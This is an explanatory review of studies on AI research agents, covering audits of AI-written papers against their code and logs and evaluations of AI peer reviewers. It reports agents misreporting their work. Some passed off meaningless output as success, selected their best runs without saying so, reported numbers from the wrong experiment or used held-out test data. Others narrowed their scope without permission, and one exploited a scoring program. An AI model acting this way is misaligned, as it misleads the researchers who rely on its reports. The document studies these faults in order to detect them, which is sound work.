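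Newer models have since replaced both of those tested. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the work on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested all three, along with later models, in *Into the Unknown*, a study with a related design. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 projects covered subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all could be done in code. For each project, the scientist stated what a follow-up would have to achieve. An AI system turned these conditions into a detailed checklist, which the scientists then corrected.

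Nine agents wrote a paper on each project. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, but a single failed item was enough to fail a paper, and the checklist included items such as a timestamped plan. Only one submission passed every item about the material it had to deliver. The partial scores are more informative. GPT-6 Astra satisfied at least 90% of the scientist's conditions for success on four of the 15 projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on three. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, did so on none.

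Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 34 of them, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement, then either wrote up the shortfall or continued with a poorer solution. One agent found that its method did worse than the existing one on all three new materials it was meant to handle, then wrote the paper. Agents behaved in much the same way in the shadow evaluations, which covered other fields and used other models.

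However, GPT-6 Astra, not the scientists, graded the papers, so the highest-scoring model was also grading its own work. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 is easier to believe because the judge came from a competing developer.

### Earlier systems, and what has changed

Specialists who examined the first version of The AI Scientist found much cruder faults. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The three researchers knew the subject well enough to recognize old ideas. They gave the system two ideas and working code, and it added ten ideas of its own, using a GPT-4o model from May 2024.

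Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system described micro-batching as new, although it is a standard technique in which a model learns from a few examples at a time. In one experiment meant to save energy, the reported accuracy improved but the computing used also increased. The papers cited a median of five sources, and several contained invented numbers. Some still had placeholder text where the conclusions should have been. Beel and colleagues compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate close to a deadline. But they were impressed that a complete paper cost $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of human work, and they warned that a hurried reviewer might not realize a machine had written it.

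Coding was still a serious obstacle later in 2025. A small team gave four projects to agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, and only one succeeded, producing a paper accepted at Agents4Science that year. The three failed projects required the agents to train complex models or coordinate several agents. In one, training kept running out of time, and the coding agent replaced the planned method with a much simpler one, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. The agents also reported success on meaningless output, such as an error of exactly zero.

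The fourth project only required analyzing text from language models. It tried to detect attempts to get around a model's safety training by checking how much the model's answers varied. The method did not work, so the system turned to explaining why, and that explanation became the paper. People had chosen the ideas and toned down the draft's exaggerated claims. Readers could not tell from the paper's acceptance at that conference that the other three projects had failed.

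By mid-2026, coding was largely no longer the obstacle. The agents in the shadow evaluations did all of the engineering. Their papers cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the original papers. The agents also abandoned attractive claims when the results went against them, whereas the 2025 agents had tended to celebrate. Part of the improvement comes from larger budgets, since thousands of dollars per project pays for far more checking than $15. Originality has improved less. The first AI Scientist presented micro-batching as new. Models improved over the next two years, but Nguyen found that the TabPFN agent's main proposal was also already in the literature.

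### The Kosmos audit

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check claims one at a time instead of giving a whole paper a single score. Kosmos is a system from Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a broad objective from a scientist and works on them for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then produces reports in which each statement cites either an analysis or a publication.

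The company's researchers took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they rested on data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Mitchener and colleagues published.

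| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretation comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The gap between this figure and the other two is still larger than chance would usually produce.

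There are good reasons to expect such a gap. A statement from data analysis usually reports what some code computed, so a second analyst with the same data should get the same number. A statement from the literature can be checked against the text, although a system can misread a paper or miss one that disagrees. An interpretation goes beyond both, and a bad inference doesn't cause a software error that would reveal it. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos often confuses statistical significance with scientific importance, and their evaluators noticed that it tends to make excessively strong claims.

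In one of its showcase results, Kosmos analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. Its figures for the most affected substances almost exactly matched those of the human researchers who had collected the data, and it reached their main conclusion, that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that the cells were not making new ones, which the data could not show. The data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and ruling out new production requires measuring rates over time.

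Mitchener and colleagues say that each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims. At the audited accuracy of 79%, about five of those would be wrong, and the reader would not know which. Some would be harmless details, but others might be essential to the argument. The citations let a scientist trace any claim to its source, though the developers admit that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable results.

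Kosmos's own makers produced the audit and chose the three reports as representative. The audit also didn't assess whether Kosmos ran the right analyses. A statement counted as accurate if an expert could reproduce it, even if it was unimportant, and Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret.

### Trustworthiness and quality

In all these studies, the systems did best when something outside the model, such as a program crash or a published source, could correct them. They did worst at interpreting results and judging their value. Most of the specialists' complaints about originality and research judgment concern the quality of the work rather than its truth. An unoriginal paper can still be true, and readers who know that it repeats earlier work may have more reason to believe it.

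The TabPFN paper is a fair example of honest but weak research. Nguyen gave it the lowest possible score and called its honesty "commendable". Kirgis and colleagues searched the code and logs of both main runs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. Fujimura's five papers were similar. The two AI reviewers gave them average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. Those reviewers were not specialists, so their marks for correctness are weaker evidence than Nguyen's remark.

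Poor judgment is a reason for distrust when it affects the conclusion. The TabPFN agent reported its experiments faithfully, but its claim that no internal signal could work was unjustified. Readers who believed every number would have been misled about what the numbers established. Kosmos's weaker interpretations have the same fault, which is more dangerous when the conclusion is striking because people are more likely to act on it.

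Lee and colleagues scored integrity separately from scientific success, and 114 of their 135 papers failed the integrity check. Opus 4.8 failed it on all 15 projects, despite its clean record in the shadow evaluations. Definitions explain some of the difference, because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception in favor of a better story, while the integrity check also counted careless mismatches between a paper and its code. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 projects but fully met the scientist's standard on none of them, so by that measure most of its papers were truthful accounts of research that the scientists would not have considered good enough.

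## Audits of AI papers against the code and logs behind them

A reader who has only the manuscript can't check whether the experiments happened as described, but an auditor who also has the code and execution log can. Several teams have done such audits since 2025. In some audits nearly every paper failed, and in one nearly every paper passed.

### Four tests on an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the template-free version of The AI Scientist. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks (the shared datasets on which researchers compare methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and post-hoc selection.

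The researchers made up a task so that no language model could have seen it in training. A model that has read hundreds of papers about a well-known dataset may remember the results, or may choose the dataset because it is popular rather than because it is easy. Each item in the task is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the row is labeled "accept" or "reject". A rule combines several conditions, for example that the row has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and its number of squares is even. The automated research system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labeled examples. Because the researchers wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how hard each dataset was.

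For the benchmark test, the researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and told the system to pick four. Next to each name they put a "best previous score", which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and it did much the same when the researchers removed the scores. The scores did affect The AI Scientist, which made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the scores were shown and 18% when they weren't. It seems to have favored datasets that would make its results look good, but a high previous score is also harder to beat, and the experiment doesn't show why the system preferred these datasets. Only about a third of its research plans named any dataset.

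Machine-learning researchers train a program on a training set, compare versions of it on a validation set, and use a test set once, at the end. Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program developed without access to the test labels can't predict which ones were flipped, so it should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively.

The abstract lists data leakage as a possible fault, but neither system peeked at the test data in any of its 20 runs. Some scores were still above the ceiling. The AI Scientist reached 100% in three runs and 97% in another, and Agent Laboratory once reached 71% when the ceiling was 70%. These scores arose because, according to the code, the systems had used only part of the data or generated their own dataset. This happened in five of The AI Scientist's runs and two of Agent Laboratory's. Neither of Agent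 Laboratory's two papers disclosed it, and only some of The AI Scientist's did. Readers of the other papers would have thought the scores came from the full benchmark.

To test the choice of measures, the researchers devised two that were equally reasonable. One was

shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of *C* over correctly classified rows) ÷ (sum of *C* over all rows),

where *C* is the number of different shapes in a row, from 1 to 4. The other did the same with colors. They then mislabeled 30% of the test rows that had all four shapes, or all four colors, so that one measure came out lower. With the shapes mislabeled, for instance, a simple reference program scored 68.0% on the shape measure and 71.5% on the color measure. A system that wanted to impress would report only the higher one.

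Neither system consistently chose measures that favored its own method, though their choices were arbitrary and broke the instructions. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, whether it was the higher or the lower of the two. When the color measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported both in 22 of its 40 runs, and in 16 it used other measures instead.

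Both systems failed the test for post-hoc selection. Each one compares its finished experiments and carries the best forward, and Luo and colleagues checked whether test scores influenced that choice. They took sets of five experiments in which the same one was best on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores, so that this experiment had the worst test score, and had the system choose again. A sound procedure would make the same choice both times, since test scores should play no part in it.

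| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the best test score about half the time, even when that experiment had done worst on everything else.

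### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a system produces 20 variants of a method, every one of which would classify 80% of all possible items correctly. It scores them on the same 1,000 test items. By chance, some will do a little better than 80% and some a little worse, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points.

If the variants make their errors independently, the best of 20 will score about 82.4% on average, which is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A paper that reports only this score shows a 2.4-point gain over an equally good method. The winning variant's expected score on new test items is 80%.

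The expected best score rises to about 83.2% with 100 variants, but is only about 80.7% with 20 variants and 10,000 test items. Variants of one program tend to get the same items wrong, which makes the inflation smaller than in this example. The usual remedy is to choose the best variant on validation data and run only that variant on the test data.

Auditors have also found agents selecting their best results in ordinary runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a case from InnovationEval, a study by the research group Epoch AI. Agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Once Epoch AI discounted the selection that the task's rules didn't allow, little of the improvement remained.

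A related fault turned up in papers by The AI Scientist. The model that writes the paper receives summaries from all four stages of the tree search, and it can report a score from one branch while the system submits the code from another. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, reran the submitted code for 12 of the system's papers and traced four wrong scores to this cause. In one case, a paper about placing language models on graphics processors, the code scored 22.79 but the text reported 25.39, a figure from an ablation experiment. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but in one of the four cases the paper reported a lower score than its code produced, so some of the errors may have come from confusion between branches.

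### What an auditor gains from the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much logs and code help an auditor. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 research projects, half of them with the fault. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify the projects with the fault, given either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Guessing would be right half the time.

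| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the papers. It was a model from May 2025, and a current one would probably get more out of a paper. But if a paper leaves out 19 of 20 runs, no auditor can recover them from its text, so having the log should remain an advantage for detecting post-hoc selection.

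At 74% accuracy, the auditor's verdicts still need a human check before anyone acts on them. It caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would have it. The researchers had to plant some of the faults themselves, including data leakage, and edit the code and logs to match. Natural faults may leave fainter traces, and some leave none in the log.

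How a system keeps its records also seems to affect how accurately it can be audited. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that saves checkpoints and records where each result came from. Separate audit agents use these records to find errors in its claims, and scientists working with the system used them to prevent test-data leakage and detect forbidden downloads. Audits were less accurate on records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent. The comparison favors DiscoveryAgent because its developers built the auditing tools around their own format. Still, it makes sense that an auditor would do better with records designed for auditing.

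### The integrity check in Into the Unknown

Into the Unknown, an October 2026 test of nine agents on scientists' open problems, includes the largest audit of recent models. Of the agents' 135 papers, 114 failed its integrity check. Lee and colleagues told the agents in advance what the check required, for example that every number in a paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had no time limit, and the software relaunched each one up to five times to review and improve its work.

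A paper failed if it missed a single integrity item. Only three agents had any paper that passed.

| Agent | Papers passing every integrity item, out of 15 | Papers passing at least 90% of items | Average share of items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
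| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

The strict rule makes little difference overall. Six agents had no paper that passed even 90% of the items, so a few trivial errors don't explain their failures. Many of the other three agents' papers failed because of only one or two items.

In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. The judge flagged 23 for using held-out data during development, the kind of fault that Luo and colleagues had looked for but not found in the earlier systems. Only two presented hard-coded values (numbers typed into the program) as computed results.

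The agents did not catch such errors in their own reviews. In 58 of the 64 runs whose records Lee and colleagues read, the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, but the program took its list from the same script. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned ones had never run, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews. In 21 of the 64 runs, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission.

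Other researchers have begun to test such conduct directly. Ding and colleagues list SciIntegrity-Bench among new tests of whether agents uphold academic integrity. The Corral study, also from 2026, examines whether agents revise their beliefs in response to evidence.

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, including its own, and the majority result decided each checklist item. Repeated grading removes random errors but not a model's consistent preference for its own style of work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again with the same instructions and checklist. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, and GPT-6 Astra passed six. The two judges gave the same verdict on 22 papers.

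The second judge, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, also rated the OpenAI agents the most reliable, failing them on 1.3% of integrity items, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's agents and 23.9% for the open-weight models. Self-preference is therefore probably not the main reason OpenAI's agents came first, though it could have affected the exact count of 11. Compared with the official judge, Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but with only 30 papers, that could be chance. The sample deliberately included many papers that had passed, so its pass rates don't apply to all 135. The comparison does show that the number of papers called honest depends heavily on which model judges them.

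### Numbers from the wrong place

A failed integrity check can mean that an agent invented a result or that it copied a real one from the wrong file. In their paper Into the Unknown, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to find out which was more common. They first broke down the judge's verdicts by type. Items about whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, compared with 38% for items about whether numbers traced to the logs and 1% for items about hard-coded values. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

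The researchers then searched the agent's files for the sources of 256 numbers from 18 papers. After they removed settings and other numbers that were not results, 211 remained. Of these, 158 could be traced to the right result, 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and six did not appear at all. The researchers had sampled some kinds of numbers more heavily than others. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong experiment, run or measure.

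One agent reported a fidelity (a measure of closeness to the correct quantum state) of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's score. Others reported the result of a single run as an average over several, or a standard deviation as a mean.

The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence against invention than it seems, because the files contain so many numbers. When the researchers slightly altered numbers from the papers to make them wrong, about 88% of the altered numbers also appeared somewhere in the files. Most invented numbers would therefore turn up by chance too. The baseline's fidelity is a convincing mix-up because four digits match and the quantity is of the right kind. In another case, the paper said a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a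 coincidence. The six numbers with no match are equally ambiguous, since an agent may compute a value correctly and never save it.

The fix depends on whether an agent mixes up its results or invents them. Software could help prevent mix-ups by inserting numbers into the paper directly from labeled files. This would do much less to stop an agent that invents results, because the agent could also invent the files.

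Either way, an auditor can't confirm a number just by finding it in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the right source in four steps:

1. It extracts each decimal number or percentage from the paper, along with the words around it or the headings of its table.
2. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to that number.
3. It scores each match by how many words its label and file name share with the text in the paper.
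4. It repeats the search with ten nearby false values, and certifies the number only if its score is high enough and beats all ten.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The checker found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. In another paper, 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting.

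Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certificates the checker issued. Because the checker is cautious, it certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers. In the final test sample, most of the numbers it rejected had a proper source, so a rejection is only a reason for a person to look. A language model given the same evidence found nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker.

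The researchers ran the checker on 99 papers that contained suitable numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge looked at only two or three items about tracing numbers in each paper, so it may have checked the headline figures and missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, because some of Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers were traceable, but the checker failed to match them because they appeared in crowded sentences.

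### ScientistTwo's clean audit

The most favorable results come from a team at Google. Its audit has four checks, which Meng and colleagues first applied to 75 papers from five systems. The auditors reran the code to see whether it reproduced the main score. They used language models to look for code that broke the task's rules and to assess whether the method section matched the code. A search of academic databases identified hallucinated references. The tasks were practical computing problems, such as reducing the cost of copying data between cloud regions, and a fixed program scored the solutions to each one.

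| System | Main score reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | Hallucinated references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (template-free) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
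| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne themselves. They designed it to attach a source to every factual claim while drafting, and a separate step checks these sources before the paper is final. They acknowledge that the results for rule-breaking and for whether papers match their code are unfair to The AI Scientist, because they had to rewrite many of its instructions to make it work on these tasks.

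In September 2026, Nam, Yoon and colleagues applied the same audit to a successor system in *ScientistTwo*. The system, also called ScientistTwo, starts from a published machine-learning paper and tries to improve on its method. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, at an average cost of about $3,800 each. In the 49 papers audited, every main score could be reproduced, no code broke the rules, every method section matched the paper's code, and none of the 1,814 references was invented.

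These perfect results partly reflect steps designed to pass the audit. ScientistTwo's agents discard rule-breaking solutions, search for and correct invented references, and compare the method section with the code. Without these agents, one of 50 projects had rule-breaking code, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and only 39 of 50 method sections matched the code. Correcting an invented reference improves a paper, but when a system repairs its papers until they pass four checks, a perfect score on those checks is little evidence about faults they don't cover.

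### Why the audits disagree

The choice of model can't explain much of the gap between ScientistTwo and Into the Unknown. ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8 for coding and Gemini 3.6 Flash for other work, but none of Opus 4.8's papers in Into the Unknown passed the integrity check.

Scaffolding, the software that organizes a model's work, clearly affects how reliable the resulting papers are. All five systems in the ScientistOne audit ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the share of invented references ranged from zero to 21%. DeepScientist wrote its references from the model's memory, while ScientistOne and The AI Scientist retrieved theirs from a database. AutoResearchClaw's writing stage had no access to the logic of the program it was describing, and only three of its 15 method sections matched the code. Developers can remove these specific causes of failure by changing the scaffolding.

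The repair agents account for only part of ScientistTwo's advantage. Even without them, 78% of its method sections matched the code, while the judge in Into the Unknown found a mismatch in every paper by Opus 4.8. The rest of the scaffolding may have helped, but the two audits also applied different standards. In the Google audit, a method section fails only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm. A paper that claimed ten repeats when only nine were run would probably pass, but it could fail Lee and colleagues' integrity check. The Google audit also verifies only one main score per paper, while Into the Unknown required every reported number to be traceable.

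ScientistTwo's tasks also made honest reporting easier. It began with a working method, published code and a score to beat. When no idea beat the score, the run ended without a paper, so the audit covered only successes. About half the problems in Into the Unknown were exploratory, such as finding the conditions under which a theory fails, and the agents had to design the test themselves. They also had to submit a paper even when the research had gone badly, which left them with more shortfalls to describe accurately.

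Google researchers built ScientistTwo and also designed and ran the audit, with several people working on both the system and the audit. In the ScientistOne study, people confirmed the suspected faults in scores, rule-following and references, which protects against false accusations but not against missed faults. For example, one DeepScientist solution exploited the scoring program by rearranging a table, but it counted as clean because only two of five AI judges noticed. Differences in tasks and standards could explain much of the gap without any bias by Google, but nobody can tell how much until outsiders audit ScientistTwo's papers by the stricter rules.

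A paper can pass all four of Google's checks even if its result was selected post hoc. ScientistTwo tries many ideas, compares the successful ones on the full benchmark, and reports the winner's results in the paper. Unless some of a task's data is held back until the end, this is the same procedure as in the 20-variant example. Rerunning the winning code on the same 1,000 items would give 82.4% again, so the score would pass the audit. Nam and colleagues report a median gain of 7.7% over the published methods, but measuring how much of that gain is real would require fresh test data.

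## Studies of AI reviewers

Few papers have their code and logs audited. An AI reviewer is a language model prompted to assess a paper as a peer reviewer would. It is far cheaper than an audit, and its supporters see it as the way to check more papers than people can read. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reviewed the 22,977 papers in the main review phase in less than a day, for under $1 each.

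Developers of automated research systems also use AI reviewers to grade the systems' output. Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist writes better papers with newer models and more computing power, but they base this finding on scores from the system's own Automated Reviewer. If AI reviewers reward polish, such scores can rise without the research improving.

### The AI Scientist's own reviewer

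Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on two sets of ICLR papers that had already been accepted or rejected. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and the model might have seen those decisions in training. The other set had papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on the older papers and 66% on the newer ones, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The human figure, also 66%, comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measures how well one committee's decisions matched the other's.

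The same total can hide opposite errors, as it does here:

| Error | Human committees | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a paper that the conference rejected (false positive) | 17% | 52% |
| Rejects a paper that the conference accepted (false negative) | 52% | 17% |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions deserve acceptance. The Automated Reviewer would pass 83 of them, along with 468 of the 900 others. At the human rates, reviewers would pass 48 good papers and 153 bad ones. Only 15% of the papers the AI passed would be good, compared with 24% for humans. Only 17 of the 449 papers the AI rejected would be good, so it could be a useful first filter, but its approval is weak evidence that a paper deserves acceptance.

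Lu and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines how many accepted papers a reviewer finds with how often its acceptances are right. The AI scored 0.67 and the human committees 0.49. Most of the AI's lead comes from the choice of papers. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 sample, while the NeurIPS committee that served as the standard accepted about 27%, and correct acceptances are easier to make when a larger share of papers qualifies. If 27% had been accepted and the AI's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 score would be about 0.51.

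These figures count a paper as "deserving" only if a conference accepted it. Some of the AI's apparent errors may therefore be cases where the AI was right and the committee was wrong, and even matching every decision would not show that a reviewer can tell whether a paper's results are true. The test papers were conference submissions, nearly all from years before automated research systems existed, so it is unknown whether the error rates hold for the AI-generated papers that the Automated Reviewer normally grades.

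### Newer models and what their scores predict

More recent models' scores match conference decisions somewhat better. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested his own reviewing platform on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected. He registered his hypotheses before comparing any score with a decision. He measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The platform reached 0.82 with a cheap model, and 0.87 on 100 of the papers with the stronger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt instead of the platform reached 0.80 on the same 100 papers, and the difference between 0.87 and 0.80 could be due to chance.

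Low scores were more informative than high ones. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth and 18% of those in the highest-scoring fifth. However, the sample had a far higher share of accepted papers than the real conference, which accepted about 27% of submissions. At that rate, rejected papers would make up roughly 96% of the low-scoring papers and more than a third of the high-scoring ones.

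AI reviewers also have trouble telling good papers from excellent ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on another 300 papers from the same conference. ICLR had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters, and chosen 100 for talks, a much rarer honor. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none rated the talks above the posters. The median human rating was 4 for rejected papers, 5.3 for posters and 6.5 for talks. The comparison slightly favors the human reviewers, because each human rating was an average of several reviews and the conference had used those reviews to make its decisions.

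Whether a paper gets published depends on both whether it is right and whether it matters. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, tried to separate the two in finance. They had GPT-4o score 276 conference papers for originality, significance, correctness and clarity, then checked which ones a top-three finance journal published within two years. The scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. The same was true of GPT-5's scores. When they gave GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees that stresses the importance of the research question, only its correctness scores predicted publication.

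Only 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between the significance scores and publication. The pattern is still believable because agents have the same weakness when they do research, and users of AAAI's reviews complained about it more than about anything else.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

At AAAI's 2026 conference, each paper in the main review phase received one review labeled as AI-generated, along with at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. The system read the PDF in five stages, covering the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run short programs to test the mathematics. It then critiqued and revised its draft review.

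Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. On a five-point scale, they rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

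The survey was voluntary, and authors supplied about two thirds of the ratings of human reviews but less than a third of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors have a reason to resent human reviews, which come with scores that can get their papers rejected, and the AI's lead was larger among authors than among committee members. The ratings are good evidence that many people found the reviews helpful, but weaker evidence that AI reviews are more accurate.

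Biswas and colleagues also measured accuracy more directly. They had a language model plant one fault in each of 783 versions of published papers, then counted how often the review system found it.

| Kind of planted fault | Found by a single prompt | Found by the full AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
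| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The extra stages clearly help. A second model checked whether each review had found the fault. The figures do not include false alarms, so a system that flagged everything as a fault would also score well. Faults that a model inserts into a finished paper may be easier to spot than the ones researchers make. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the model credits for the pilot.

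### AI in the reviews that people submit

ICLR had run a more modest trial the year before, in which an AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 suggested how to make vague comments specific, pointed to passages in the paper that already answered a reviewer's question, and flagged rude remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see the advice, and the reviewer could ignore it.

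Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received advice, compared with 9% in the control group. Two researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Those pairs came from reviewers who had taken most of the advice, so the average benefit was smaller. Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

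Because the choice was random, the study shows that the advice caused more revisions, but not that the reviews became more accurate. The agent rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because its designers let it do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. NeurIPS planned another randomized experiment for 2026, in which reviewers would work either alone or with a language model, with two levels of guidance on how to use it.

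Many reviewers have used AI without waiting for an official tool. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's detector classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half. Emi's company, Pangram, sells AI detection, so it gains from such findings. As a sensible control, it also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and none were classified as fully AI-generated.

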